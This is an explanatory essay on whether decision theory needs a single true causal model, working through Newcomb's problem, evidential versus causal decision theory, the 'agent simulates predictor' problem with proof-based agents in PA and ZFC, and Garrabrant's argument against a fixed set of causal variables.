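# Does decision theory need a single true causal model of the world?

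## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and the claim of one true model

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the products, then chooses the act with the highest total. Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome conditional on performing the act, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the act would cause the outcome. The two theories usually agree, because when an act is correlated with an outcome, it is usually because the act causes it. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

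Causal decision theory (CDT) requires an account of what causes what. Many recent writers give that account as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects among a few variables, and someone has to choose the variables before drawing any arrows. If a different set of variables could change CDT's advice, it matters whether one set is the right one. This raises the question of whether decision theory needs a single true causal model of the world. Much of the argument over that question goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

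### The puzzle

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the following version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who was right in 99% of her past predictions predicts the choice, and she puts the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicts one-boxing.

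| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The record of past players is a reason to one-box, since nearly everyone who did so left with $1 million and nearly everyone who took both boxes left with $1,000. But two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, and nothing the agent does now can change which column she is in. Philosophers remain divided. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

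The story can be misread, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tries to prevent this with thirteen conditions. Several are causal. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The agent has ample time to think afterwards, and this thinking has no effect on what is in the opaque box.

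The predictor must also be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two. An overall record of 99% is not enough. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who always guesses "both" has that record without ever filling the opaque box. The agent also must not know anything about herself that shifts the odds. Neal discusses a contestant, borrowed from an earlier paper, who is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that the predictor asked her about nothing else and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes. She can work out that the opaque box is empty before she decides, so her choice tells her nothing new and the puzzle no longer arises.

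### Questions, arrows and interventions

A variable here is a question about the world. Formally, it is a partition, which divides the set of possible worlds into non-empty, non-overlapping groups that together include every world. Each group is one answer to the question. In Filan's (2021) interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, the mathematician Garrabrant suggests that the quick way to specify a partition is to ask a question.

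Suppose that worlds differ only in what the agent takes and what the opaque box holds. Then there are four worlds, one for each cell of the table. The question "What does the agent take?" divides them by row, and "Is the box full?" divides them by column. "Was the prediction right?" divides them diagonally, with one-boxing with a full box and two-boxing with an empty box in one pair and the two mismatches in the other. The answers to any two of these questions determine the answer to the third. Nothing in the set of four worlds makes any two of the questions more basic than the remaining one.

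A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from direct causes to their effects. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. No chain of arrows may lead from a variable back to itself because, according to the textbook chapter *Intervention*, the arrows represent causation, and causation flows in only one direction.

The same chapter begins with a graph of Newcomb's problem in which the choice and the state of the world are two unconnected causes of the outcome. It labels this graph misleading because it leaves out why predictions match choices. Adding a common cause fixes this, namely something about the agent that shapes both what she does and what the predictor expects. The graph in Yudkowsky and Soares, slightly simplified, has five variables. PREDISPOSITION has one arrow to ACT and another to PREDICTION. PREDICTION has an arrow to BOX. ACT and BOX each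 have an arrow to PAYOFF, but no chain of arrows leads from ACT to BOX.

Each variable in such a graph comes with a probability for its values given the values of its parents, and the product of these is the probability of a complete history:

P(predisposition) × P(act | predisposition) × P(prediction | predisposition) × P(box | prediction) × P(payoff | act, box)

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts the arrows that normally lead into it. Computing the effect of do(ACT = one-box) means deleting the factor P(act | predisposition), setting the act to "one-box" in the last factor, and leaving the other factors unchanged. Only the probabilities of variables downstream of ACT can change. As Everitt and colleagues note, the operation is undefined until someone specifies a graph. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised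 Causal Graphs*, add that a causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. For ACT, one can measure the variable by watching the agent's hand and intervene on it by pushing the hand.

### Working the two sums

Write s for the state of the opaque box, full or empty, and u(a, s) for the money that act a brings in that state, with each dollar worth as much as the next. EDT ranks acts by

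V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

and CDT ranks them by

U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s).

EDT calculates expected utility using probabilities conditional on each choice, which it takes from the predictor's record. The probability that the opaque box is full is 0.99 given that the agent one-boxes and 0.01 given that the agent two-boxes.

V(one-box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

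CDT uses the causal graph. Because BOX is not downstream of ACT, intervening on ACT does not change the probability p that the box is full.

U(one-box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

CDT values two-boxing $1,000 above one-boxing for every value of p. If the agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, for example, CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. The predictor's accuracy doesn't change this gap, but it does affect which act EDT recommends. By Neal's calculation, EDT recommends one-boxing once accuracy exceeds 0.5005, so the two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

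Yudkowsky and Soares stress that agents who reliably follow CDT here will mostly find the opaque box empty. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and they point to a similar case in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. The graph is the one above with new labels (the lesion in place of PREDISPOSITION, smoking in place of two-boxing, cancer in place of the prediction), so the calculations work the same way. CDT favours smoking, and simple EDT favours giving it up. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject CDT, agree with its answer in this case.

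Redrawing the arrows changes the CDT calculation. If an arrow from ACT to PREDICTION is added and read causally, do(ACT = one-box) makes a full box 99% likely, and the CDT expected payoffs become $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. MacDermott and colleagues draw such an arrow in a version of the problem meant to record only statistical association, and they warn that it does not represent a causal relationship.

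Changing the variables can also change the answer. Because BOX is not downstream of ACT, P(s | do(a)) is just P(s), and many presentations of CDT use that shorter form. If the two states are "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" instead of "full" and "empty", and a right prediction has probability 0.99, the short form gives one-boxing 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing $11,000. This reverses the ranking, although the worlds and payoffs are the same. David Lewis pointed out in 1981, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, that the short formula depends on how the states are divided. He restricted it to states that describe what does and does not depend causally on the agent's acts.

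The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the traditional rule that the states in such tables must be independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem, statistical and causal independence pick out different tables. Whether the prediction is right is statistically independent of the act, since accuracy is 99% either way. But it depends causally on the act, because once the contents of the box are fixed, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction was right. The contents are causally independent of the act but statistically dependent on it. If we keep the right-or-wrong states and use the full formula, with P(right | do(a)), the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing returns, but that calculation uses the causal fact that the act affects whether the prediction is right.

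### Three claims inside one thesis

A canonical causal model is a causal graph whose variables and arrows are the uniquely correct ones for a situation, whoever is deciding. The thesis that decision theory needs one runs together three claims:

1. For each decision situation there is exactly one correct set of variables.
2. There is exactly one correct set of arrows on those variables.
3. Which act is rational depends on both the variables and the arrows.

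Someone can reject the claim about variables and keep most of the claim about arrows, by holding that several sets of variables are adequate and that each has its own correct arrows. Published graphs of Newcomb's problem differ in their variables. The graph in Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) has no PREDISPOSITION variable. It has one variable each for the agent's decision theory, the agent's beliefs about the situation, background facts that the predictor might consult (such as age and education), the act, the prediction and the payoff. This graph also has no arrow from act to prediction, and CDT still favours two-boxing on it. Someone who believes in one correct set of variables has to say that at most one of these graphs has it, or that both are parts of a larger graph that does.

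Even if everyone agreed on the right variables, the claim about arrows would be false if "cause" had two legitimate senses that put different arrows between those variables. The claim about choice could be false even if the other two were true. The EDT calculation above used the payoffs and two conditional probabilities but no arrows, so a person can believe that the world has exactly one causal structure and still think that a rational agent may ignore it.

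One can also accept the claim about choice and deny that there is one true model. But the advice would then depend on which acceptable model is used, unless all of them ranked the acts in the same order.

For all three claims, it matters that a correct model may exist without the agent knowing it. Sjölander's formalism uses one set of equations to describe the situation and a separate variable, M, to hold the agent's own model of it, from which the agent computes what to do. The graphs in Yudkowsky and Soares also represent the agent's model, though they consider only agents whose models are accurate. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the predictor is hiding behind a curtain and will refill the box to suit her choice. Her graph has a chain of arrows from ACT to BOX, so CDT favours one-boxing when applied to her graph but two-boxing when applied to the true one. The claim that rational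 choice "depends on" the causal model does not specify which of the two graphs is meant, and it requires a true graph to exist only if it means the true one.

Learning the causal model is harder than learning the probabilities that EDT uses. MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent could learn them by watching similar people face the same problem. For CDT she would, in principle, want a randomised trial in which an outsider assigns acts to people in a way that the predictor could not have foreseen.

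Needing causal facts to state a problem is also different from needing them to rank the acts. Neal stipulates that thinking after the boxes are full cannot affect their contents. Without that condition, the argument for two-boxing fails, so a causal fact is part of what makes the story Newcomb's problem. That doesn't mean the agent must use the fact in choosing, and an evidential decision theorist who accepts all of Neal's conditions still does the calculation without it. Some writers doubt that the story fully specifies a problem. Neal reports that Wolpert and Benford (2011) found it could describe two different problems, one where the prediction is accurate given the choice and one where prediction and choice are statistically independent. He replies that the second leaves out the predictor's skill, and that a prediction can depend on a choice statistically without depending on it causally.

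Standard causal inference starts from a given list of variables, so it is not meant to settle the claim about variables. In a slide praising the method developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Garrabrant describes its input as a collection of variables and a joint probability distribution over them, from which Pearl can infer causal relationships. Some lists are ruled out. Sjölander, for instance, requires a list to include every common cause of any two variables already on it, so a graph of Newcomb's problem with only ACT, PREDICTION and PAYOFF is inadequate. But such a rule does not establish whether exactly one list is adequate. Garrabrant came to doubt, for reasons that arose in decision theory, that the list should be a starting point. His essay *Saving Time* (2021), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an effort to rescue the concept of time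 from the causal loops that certain decision problems seem to create, including problems where the agent can work out the prediction before choosing.

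## Agents that can simulate their predictor

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor usually knows enough about the agent to foresee the choice, while the agent knows little about her except her record. In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before choosing. Drescher said he had distilled it from variants of the prisoner's dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. (In that game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do.) Vladimir Slepnev published Drescher's problem on the forum LessWrong in 2011, together with a formal model. It is usually called "agent simulates predictor", or ASP. Much of the work on it consists of forum posts, and LessWrong's index page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists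 eight of them.

### Why more computing power seems to cost money

The predictor in ASP relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and of how much the agent can compute, rather than running the agent's program step by step. The agent, however, can run the predictor's entire program. The boxes and payoffs are the usual ones.

Drescher aimed the problem at updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of rules that choose a whole policy from a standpoint before observations, rather than an act after them. Dai proposed the first version in 2009. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe its other main idea: a UDT agent treats its choice as fixing the output of its decision algorithm, so anything that depends on that algorithm changes too. In ordinary Newcomb the prediction depends on the algorithm, so UDT favours one-boxing. A CDT agent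 takes both boxes anyway and has nothing more to lose in ASP. An agent that would otherwise one-box does, and it seems to lose because it can compute more:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
2. The probability that the box is full is now 1 or 0, and it stays there whichever act the agent considers.
3. Two-boxing therefore comes out $1,000 ahead, and the agent takes both boxes.
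4. The predictor knows that the agent will run the simulation and reason this way. It needs no simulation of its own to conclude that the agent will two-box.
5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, the agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

The same thing happens to an EDT agent. Once it has deduced that the box is empty, it assigns probability 0 to a full box given either act, so one-boxing is worth $0 and two-boxing $1,000. An EDT agent too slow to run the simulation still relies on the predictor's record and takes one box, as in ordinary Newcomb.

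Extra computing power could not hurt an agent that could ignore what it computed. If such an agent worked out the prediction but one-boxed anyway, and the predictor foresaw this, the box would be full. The agent in this problem loses because it uses the result and the predictor foresees that it will.

The prediction in the story is correct, and no event in the story conflicts with any other. Some early readers still thought the story contradicted itself, because the predictor seems to respond to the agent's decision when we work out the prediction, but the prediction seems to be the same whatever the agent decides when we work out the choice. The agent's way of evaluating its options is what looks odd. It treats the predictor like a rock with "two-box" written on it, although the predictor arrived at those words by reasoning about the agent.

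### An agent that searches for proofs

To check whether ASP is consistent, we need an exact description of the agent and the predictor. The usual model represents the agent and its environment as computer programs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a simple agent that has a list of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst, and a list of policies. For each outcome, starting with the best, it looks for a formal proof that some policy leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. If it finds none, it uses a default policy.

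The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA can describe how any computer program runs, and if a program stops, PA can prove what it outputs by listing the steps.

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the environment program calls the agent's program twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. Both calls return the same answer, so PA can prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000. Without using a causal graph, the agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, finds none, then looks for a proof that some act pays $1,000,000, finds one for one-boxing and takes one box.

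This method can fail because, in logic, a false statement implies anything. If an agent could prove that it will not two-box, it could also prove that two-boxing would bring a fortune. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a program that always outputs "Low", although "High" would yield 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program does not output "Med", so it also proves that outputting "Med" would yield 3. A proof search that evaluates this program may then recommend "Med".

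An agent evaluating itself is safer. If it found a bogus proof of this kind and acted on it, it would do what it had just proved it would not do, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA proves only truths, the bogus proof does not exist. *A model of UDT without proof limits* makes this protection explicit with a rule that the agent immediately takes any act it proves it will not take. The agent also keeps searching for a while after it finds its first proof about an act's payoff. If that proof were bogus, the extra search would find the genuine one. Together, the two proofs would show that the agent does not take the act, and the rule would make the agent take it. This cannot happen if the proof system is sound, so the agent finds only genuine proofs.

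How long the agent should search for proofs is a separate difficulty. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* objects that any fixed limit on proof length is arbitrary, since nothing in the problem determines it. The paper's agent instead has an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and so whether a proof of any length exists. The agent takes whichever act is provably best from its axioms, if there is one.

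In Slepnev's formal model of ASP, the agent checks all proofs up to some large length, and the predictor checks proofs only up to a much smaller one. The predictor has an extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. It can then reason that the agent has time to retrace the prediction and so will prove that the opaque box holds some amount X. The agent will also prove that one-boxing pays X and two-boxing pays X + $1,000. It would one-box only if it also proved that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000. That would contradict its proof that one-boxing pays X, and the extra axiom rules out such contradictions, so the predictor concludes that the agent will two-box.

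### The same two programs with their proof systems swapped

A later pair of proofs replaces the extra axiom with a second proof system, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), which most mathematicians accept as a foundation for mathematics. ZFC can prove everything PA can, and also that PA's theorems are true. PA cannot prove that its own theorems or ZFC's are true.

In both proofs, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes. It fills the opaque box if it finds the first, and leaves the box empty if it finds the second or neither. The agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which it finds one. If it finds none, it two-boxes.

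In the first proof the agent searches ZFC, but only proofs up to a length N, while the predictor searches PA without limit.

1. The agent's search must end, so PA can prove what the agent does by listing the steps. If the agent one-boxes, PA proves that it does.
2. ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true. If PA proves that the agent one-boxes, then it does.
3. ZFC therefore proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it one-boxes, which is also the condition for a full box. This proof is short, so the agent can find it if N is large enough.
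4. The agent finds no proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If it found one, it would two-box, but ZFC also proves that two-boxing goes with an empty box, so ZFC would contradict itself. Similar arguments rule out a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 or that two-boxing pays $1,000,000.
5. The agent does find a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, and it takes one box. The predictor proves this in PA and fills the box.

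This agent never works out what is in the box before it chooses. It proves only that the contents will match its choice.

In the second proof the predictor searches ZFC up to length N, and the agent searches PA without limit.

1. The predictor's search must end, so PA can prove what the predictor does by listing the steps. The agent can therefore prove whether the box is full.
2. Suppose the box is full. PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, the highest amount on the list, and the agent takes both boxes.
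3. Suppose the box is empty. PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and that one-boxing pays $0. The agent finds no proof of anything better and again takes both boxes.
4. ZFC can reproduce this argument. Because it proves that PA's theorems are true, it can rule out the possibility that a false proof in PA leads the agent to one-box. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent two-boxes.
5. The predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty.

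| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, up to length N | PA, no limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | PA, no limit | ZFC, up to length N | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The names in the left column come from *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which gets the same two results without limiting proof length and credits the original idea to Jessica Taylor. One party has stronger axioms because its oracle is for ZFC. The other has greater powers of deduction because it has a more powerful oracle, for PA plus every true statement that a certain checkable property holds for all numbers. The agent again gets the million when it has the stronger axioms and $1,000 when it has the greater powers of deduction.

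Swapping the systems gives the agent more computing power but weaker axioms. We can separate these two changes by giving both the agent and the predictor ZFC and letting only the agent search without limit. The predictor can no longer rule out that the agent's search will turn up a false theorem, so it may find no proof either way. It still leaves the box empty by default, and the agent still works this out, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Under these rules, the extra computing power is enough to produce the loss. The predictor's stronger axioms affect why the box is empty, because they let it predict the agent's choice correctly instead of failing to make a prediction.

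The axioms affect whether two-boxing is a mistake. In the second proof, the agent's system, PA, cannot prove that the predictor's system, ZFC, is consistent. If it could, ZFC could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZFC is consistent. So the agent can see what the predictor concluded but cannot prove that the predictor's conclusions are reliable. One could argue that such an agent is right to take both boxes.

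One reply to this argument is that the agent proves that one-boxing would pay $0 but cannot prove that it would pay $1,000,000. If the agent just didn't know whether to trust the predictor, one might expect it to prove neither statement, or both for bogus reasons. This asymmetry would not worry a defender of CDT, because the box is empty and taking only that box does pay $0. But someone who thinks that the prediction depends on the agent's algorithm would say that the agent has proved the wrong conditional.

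### Writing down numbers

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game with the same structure but no boxes. A human plays against a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The human doesn't know in detail how UDT works but has heard that it is very good at prediction. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because 0 would pay nothing and anything above 1 would take the total over 10. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1. She couldn't reliably get more by writing 10, since the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to choose 0.

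Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor loses, and they compare the human's ignorance to a first-mover advantage. Neither player physically moves first, but the agent reasons from the human's number, while the human needs only her general belief about UDT. In a single game, refusing to give in would just cost the agent $1, because the human has already settled on 9. Refusing would help only if people who reasoned about UDT agents in general expected them to refuse.

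Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev. One contributor to Chris Leong's LessWrong discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* could not find the game in the work they cite and claims to have devised it. The contributor also thinks Drescher distilled ASP from this game, much as Newcomb's problem is a distillation of the prisoner's dilemma. On this view, ASP is a model of bargaining in which a party known to work out the other side's position and adapt to it encourages the other side to demand a lot.

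### Seeing the contents and computing them

An agent can also learn the boxes' contents by looking, as in transparent Newcomb, where both boxes are see-through. In Drescher's version, the predictor simulates the agent looking at two full boxes and puts in the million if the simulated agent takes only one. An agent who sees the million can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, so CDT favours doing so. UDT compares policies instead. Agents whose policy is to one-box when they see the million usually find it there, while two-boxers usually don't. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that one-boxers do better here but holds that two-boxing is rational.

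In both problems the agent is certain of the boxes' contents before it chooses, but UDT favours one-boxing in transparent Newcomb and two-boxing in ASP. In transparent Newcomb the agent learns the contents by observation, and it can choose its policy as if it had not yet looked. In ASP the contents follow logically from the predictor's program, which the agent has known all along. If the agent can draw every such conclusion, it would know the contents even without its observations. Remedies therefore have the agent commit to a policy before it has computed the prediction.

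One participant in the early discussions suggested rewriting ASP to look more like transparent Newcomb. The predictor would look only for a proof that the agent one-boxes and would fill the box exactly when it found one. This also settles what happens when the search fails, which the original story left open. An agent that one-boxes whenever the box is full can do well against such a predictor, provided the predictor's limit on proof length is large enough. By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be "the agent one-boxes". If S is provable, the predictor fills the box, so the agent one-boxes and S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and the box is full. But the agent in ASP takes both boxes when it works out that the million is there, so the new rule doesn't help it.

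### Doing the opposite

An agent that knows the prediction can also act against it. Suppose its program runs the predictor's program, reads the output and does the opposite. If the predictor outputs "one-box", the agent takes both boxes, and if it outputs "two-box", the agent takes one. The prediction is wrong either way, however sophisticated the predictor is. Logicians call this kind of construction diagonalisation, and Alan Turing used it to show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

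An agent that can compute the prediction might respond to it in four ways:

| Agent's response to the prediction | Predictions that would be correct | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever it is | "One-box" | $1,000,000 |
| Two-box whatever it is | "Two-box" | $1,000 |
| Do as predicted | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

The first three rows assume a correct prediction. If the agent always does what is predicted, either prediction would be correct, and the details of the predictor's program determine which one it makes. If the agent always does the opposite, the predictor is certain to fail. Drescher's agent two-boxes whatever the prediction is, so a correct prediction exists and his story is consistent.

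Diagonalisation limits how accurately any predictor can predict agents that are able to run its program. Its record can be perfect only if none of those agents uses the prediction to do something else. An agent faces the same kind of limit when a predictor can simulate it. In a comment on *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, Garrabrant imagines that he is a deterministic machine and that a predictor simulates him, then puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes he will not pick. He can't win the dollar without an outside source of randomness. If two programs each tried to run the other in full before answering, neither would finish. ASP avoids this endless loop because the predictor reasons about the agent in general terms and doesn't have to run it.

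The same limit explains why the agent in the second proof could not trust its predictor. Suppose that it could compute the prediction and also prove that the predictor is always right. It could then prove that it two-boxes, and from that it could prove that one-boxing pays $1,001,000, because a false statement implies anything. It would therefore one-box, and the prediction would be wrong. So an agent of this kind, with a sound proof system, cannot do both. In the usual Newcomb's problem, the agent is confident that the predictor is accurate, but an agent that computes the prediction by formal proof has to do without a proof of that accuracy. This is one way in which formal ASP differs from ordinary Newcomb, besides having a faster agent.

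### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory does well in every imaginable problem. A problem could fine everyone except people who pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, and doing badly on it would not count against a decision theory. To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on how the agent decides. Leong starts from this standard. Newcomb's problem meets it, because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. Leong doubts that ASP does, because its predictor can foresee the choice only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so the algorithm itself seems to matter.

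ASP fails the standard because two agents can both one-box and receive different amounts. One decides quickly, by reasoning that the predictor can follow, and gets $1,000,000. The other simulates the predictor first and then one-boxes for reasons too complicated for the predictor to work out. The predictor finds no proof that this agent will one-box, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets nothing. But this difference does not affect Drescher's agent, because the predictor predicted its choice correctly and it received the same amount as every other correctly predicted two-boxer.

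ASP is still very different from the alphabet problem, which an agent can win only if it stops trying to maximise its payoff. ASP rewards being predictable, which is often useful, and an agent can become predictable while still maximising.

The answers to Leong use "fair" in several senses. The contributor who claims the number-writing game as their own calls a problem fair if it captures part of some real problem. By this standard ASP is fair, because it captures part of real bargaining. Another contributor had defined three classes of fair problem for UDT: single-player games drawn as trees of moves, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in the logic of provability. The three are essentially equivalent, and ASP doesn't fit into any of them. This contributor agrees with Leong that ASP seems unfair in spirit, but has found no fair class made up of ordinary programs and regards the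 question as open. A third contributor objects only to predictors that could not physically exist, such as one that never makes a mistake, and accepts arbitrary demands as part of life.

The most developed defence of ASP uses a long series of ASP problems, in which the agent and the predictor know what happened in every earlier round. The predictor is a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it finds patterns. If the agent follows a policy consistently, the predictor eventually learns it, whatever the agent's source code. Only the policy then matters, as the standard requires.

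This makes the repeated problem fair, but it also changes the incentives. If later predictors learn from what the agent does now, one-boxing now causes them to put more money in later boxes, and even a CDT agent might give up $1,000 for that. The agent has no such reason to one-box in the last round, so a predictor that can tell it is the last round will expect two-boxing, and the original difficulty returns.

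Some people doubt that a class of fair problems is worth defining. They would rather look for the decision theory that does best on the mix of problems agents are likely to face. If one theory did well on problems like ASP and badly elsewhere, and another did the reverse, an agent could identify its problem and then use the theory that does better on it. In ASP, this works only if the predictor can also foresee which theory the agent will choose.

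Others object to Slepnev's setup because the predictor has an axiom that the agent is consistent, while the agent has no matching axiom about the predictor. The agent can't be given one as well, because if each system could prove the other consistent, each could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both would be inconsistent. So only one of the two can have such an axiom, and the designer of the problem must choose which.

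Whether ASP is fair matters most when it is used to test decision theories. An argument about causal order can use an unfair problem as long as the story is consistent, and the proofs in PA and ZFC describe a consistent one. In that story, the agent works out the prediction before it chooses, and the predictor bases the prediction on what the agent will choose. Garrabrant's doubts about a fixed list of variables come from this feature.

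## The argument against one true set of variables

In his essay for MIRI, Garrabrant says his best short description of time is that time is causality. A loop of arrows in a causal graph would therefore put a variable before itself. He thinks decision problems lead to such loops because they involve two orders of events. In physical time, the predictor fills the boxes and then the agent chooses. Logical time orders facts by when reasoning or computation settles them. In logical time, the choice seems to come first, because the prediction depends on what the agent will choose. Garrabrant says he doesn't understand where logical time would come from or how anyone could learn it. He sets that aside and concentrates on the loops.

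### From a loop to a claim about variables

Garrabrant gives part of the argument in the essay and part in his interview with Filan. Combined, it has five steps:

1. When an agent simulates its predictor, the prediction comes before the act, because the agent works out the prediction and then chooses. In some sense the act also comes before the prediction, because the prediction depends on what the agent will do.
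2. A graph with only one variable for the act therefore contains a cycle, from the act to the prediction and back to the act.
3. Splitting the act into two variables removes the cycle. A coarse variable, C, records only what the agent takes, which is all the predictor works out. A fine variable, F, records every step of the agent's program as it runs. C can come before the prediction and F after it. But F fixes the value of C, and the natural way to draw this is an arrow from F to C, which points the wrong way and brings the cycle back.
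4. We could leave that arrow out and draw only a path from C to F. But then we could add a second copy of the coarse variable, C′, and compute it from F. C and C′ match in every possible world, yet one comes before F and the other after it. Nothing stops us from swapping them.
5. So there is no further fact about which copy is the earlier one. A variable is nothing beyond the information it carries.

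The essay ends with the example of the two copies, where Garrabrant concludes only that Pearl's graphs cannot yet handle variables that are abstract versions of other variables. The claim about information comes from his interview with Filan, where he calls it "variable non-realism". He presents it as the deepest difference between his outlook and Pearl's, not as something he has proved. He also says he isn't sure whether the real issue is that some variables exactly determine others, or whether that is a distraction. The opposite view, variable realism, is that a variable has causal properties beyond the information it carries, so two exact copies can have different causes and effects.

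Suppose the agent's program could run in 1,000 different ways, and 600 of them end with the agent taking one box. F then has 1,000 possible answers and C has two. If we know which run occurred, we know what the agent took, but if we know only that it took one box, 600 runs remain possible.

Garrabrant's examples all put the coarse variable first. He describes agency as "time travel", because an agent chooses an act for the sake of consequences that come later. To avoid a literal loop, he puts an abstract model of the consequences before the choice, and the choice before the actual consequences. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem he wants an abstract model of the act to come before the predictor fills the boxes.

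### When the agent cannot see the prediction

Filan asked what information a prediction could leave out if the predictor is always right. Garrabrant replied that in ordinary Newcomb, where the agent can't see how the predictor works, he wouldn't split the act. A single variable for what the agent does can feed into both the filling of the boxes and the choosing. This puts the act earlier than physics does, but it doesn't create a loop. The problem only feels circular because logical time and physical time run in opposite directions. Garrabrant's position here is narrower than the one in the essay, which uses the abstract model of the act in ordinary Newcomb too.

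He says the split becomes necessary when the agent can partly simulate the predictor and learn what it will predict. The agent's program then contains a prediction of itself, and that prediction has to leave something out. A program that runs for 1,000 steps can't simulate its whole run step by step and also do something else, because the simulation would use all 1,000 steps. The agent could also use diagonalisation, reading the prediction and then doing something different. The run can still contain an abstract fact about itself, such as a proof that the agent takes both boxes.

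So the ordinary Newcomb problem, which most of the literature discusses, gives no reason to split the act. The argument has to rest on cases in which agents reason about their own predictors or about each other.

### Two programs that cooperate because of a proof

Garrabrant's other main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two computer programs that can read each other's source code. Both are copies of FairBot, which looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

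It might seem that each FairBot would wait for the other and that both would end up betraying. But they cooperate, because of Löb's theorem:

1. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate", and suppose that S is provable.
2. Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates, provided its limit on proof length is large enough.
3. Both therefore cooperate, so S is true.
4. The proof system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, it also proves S.
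5. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

In his essay for MIRI, Garrabrant wants to say that in the FairBot case, each program's cooperation causes the other's "in some sense". He considers allowing several kinds of "before", so that one event could come first from the agent's perspective and another from the perspective of physics. He thinks there probably are many such orders, but that they don't resolve this case. The two programs are in the same position, and he isn't sure which direction of time to associate with which program. He also thinks the loop is an important part of the structure, and that giving each program its own order would miss it. He proposes that an abstract proof of cooperation comes first and that the full runs of both programs come after it.

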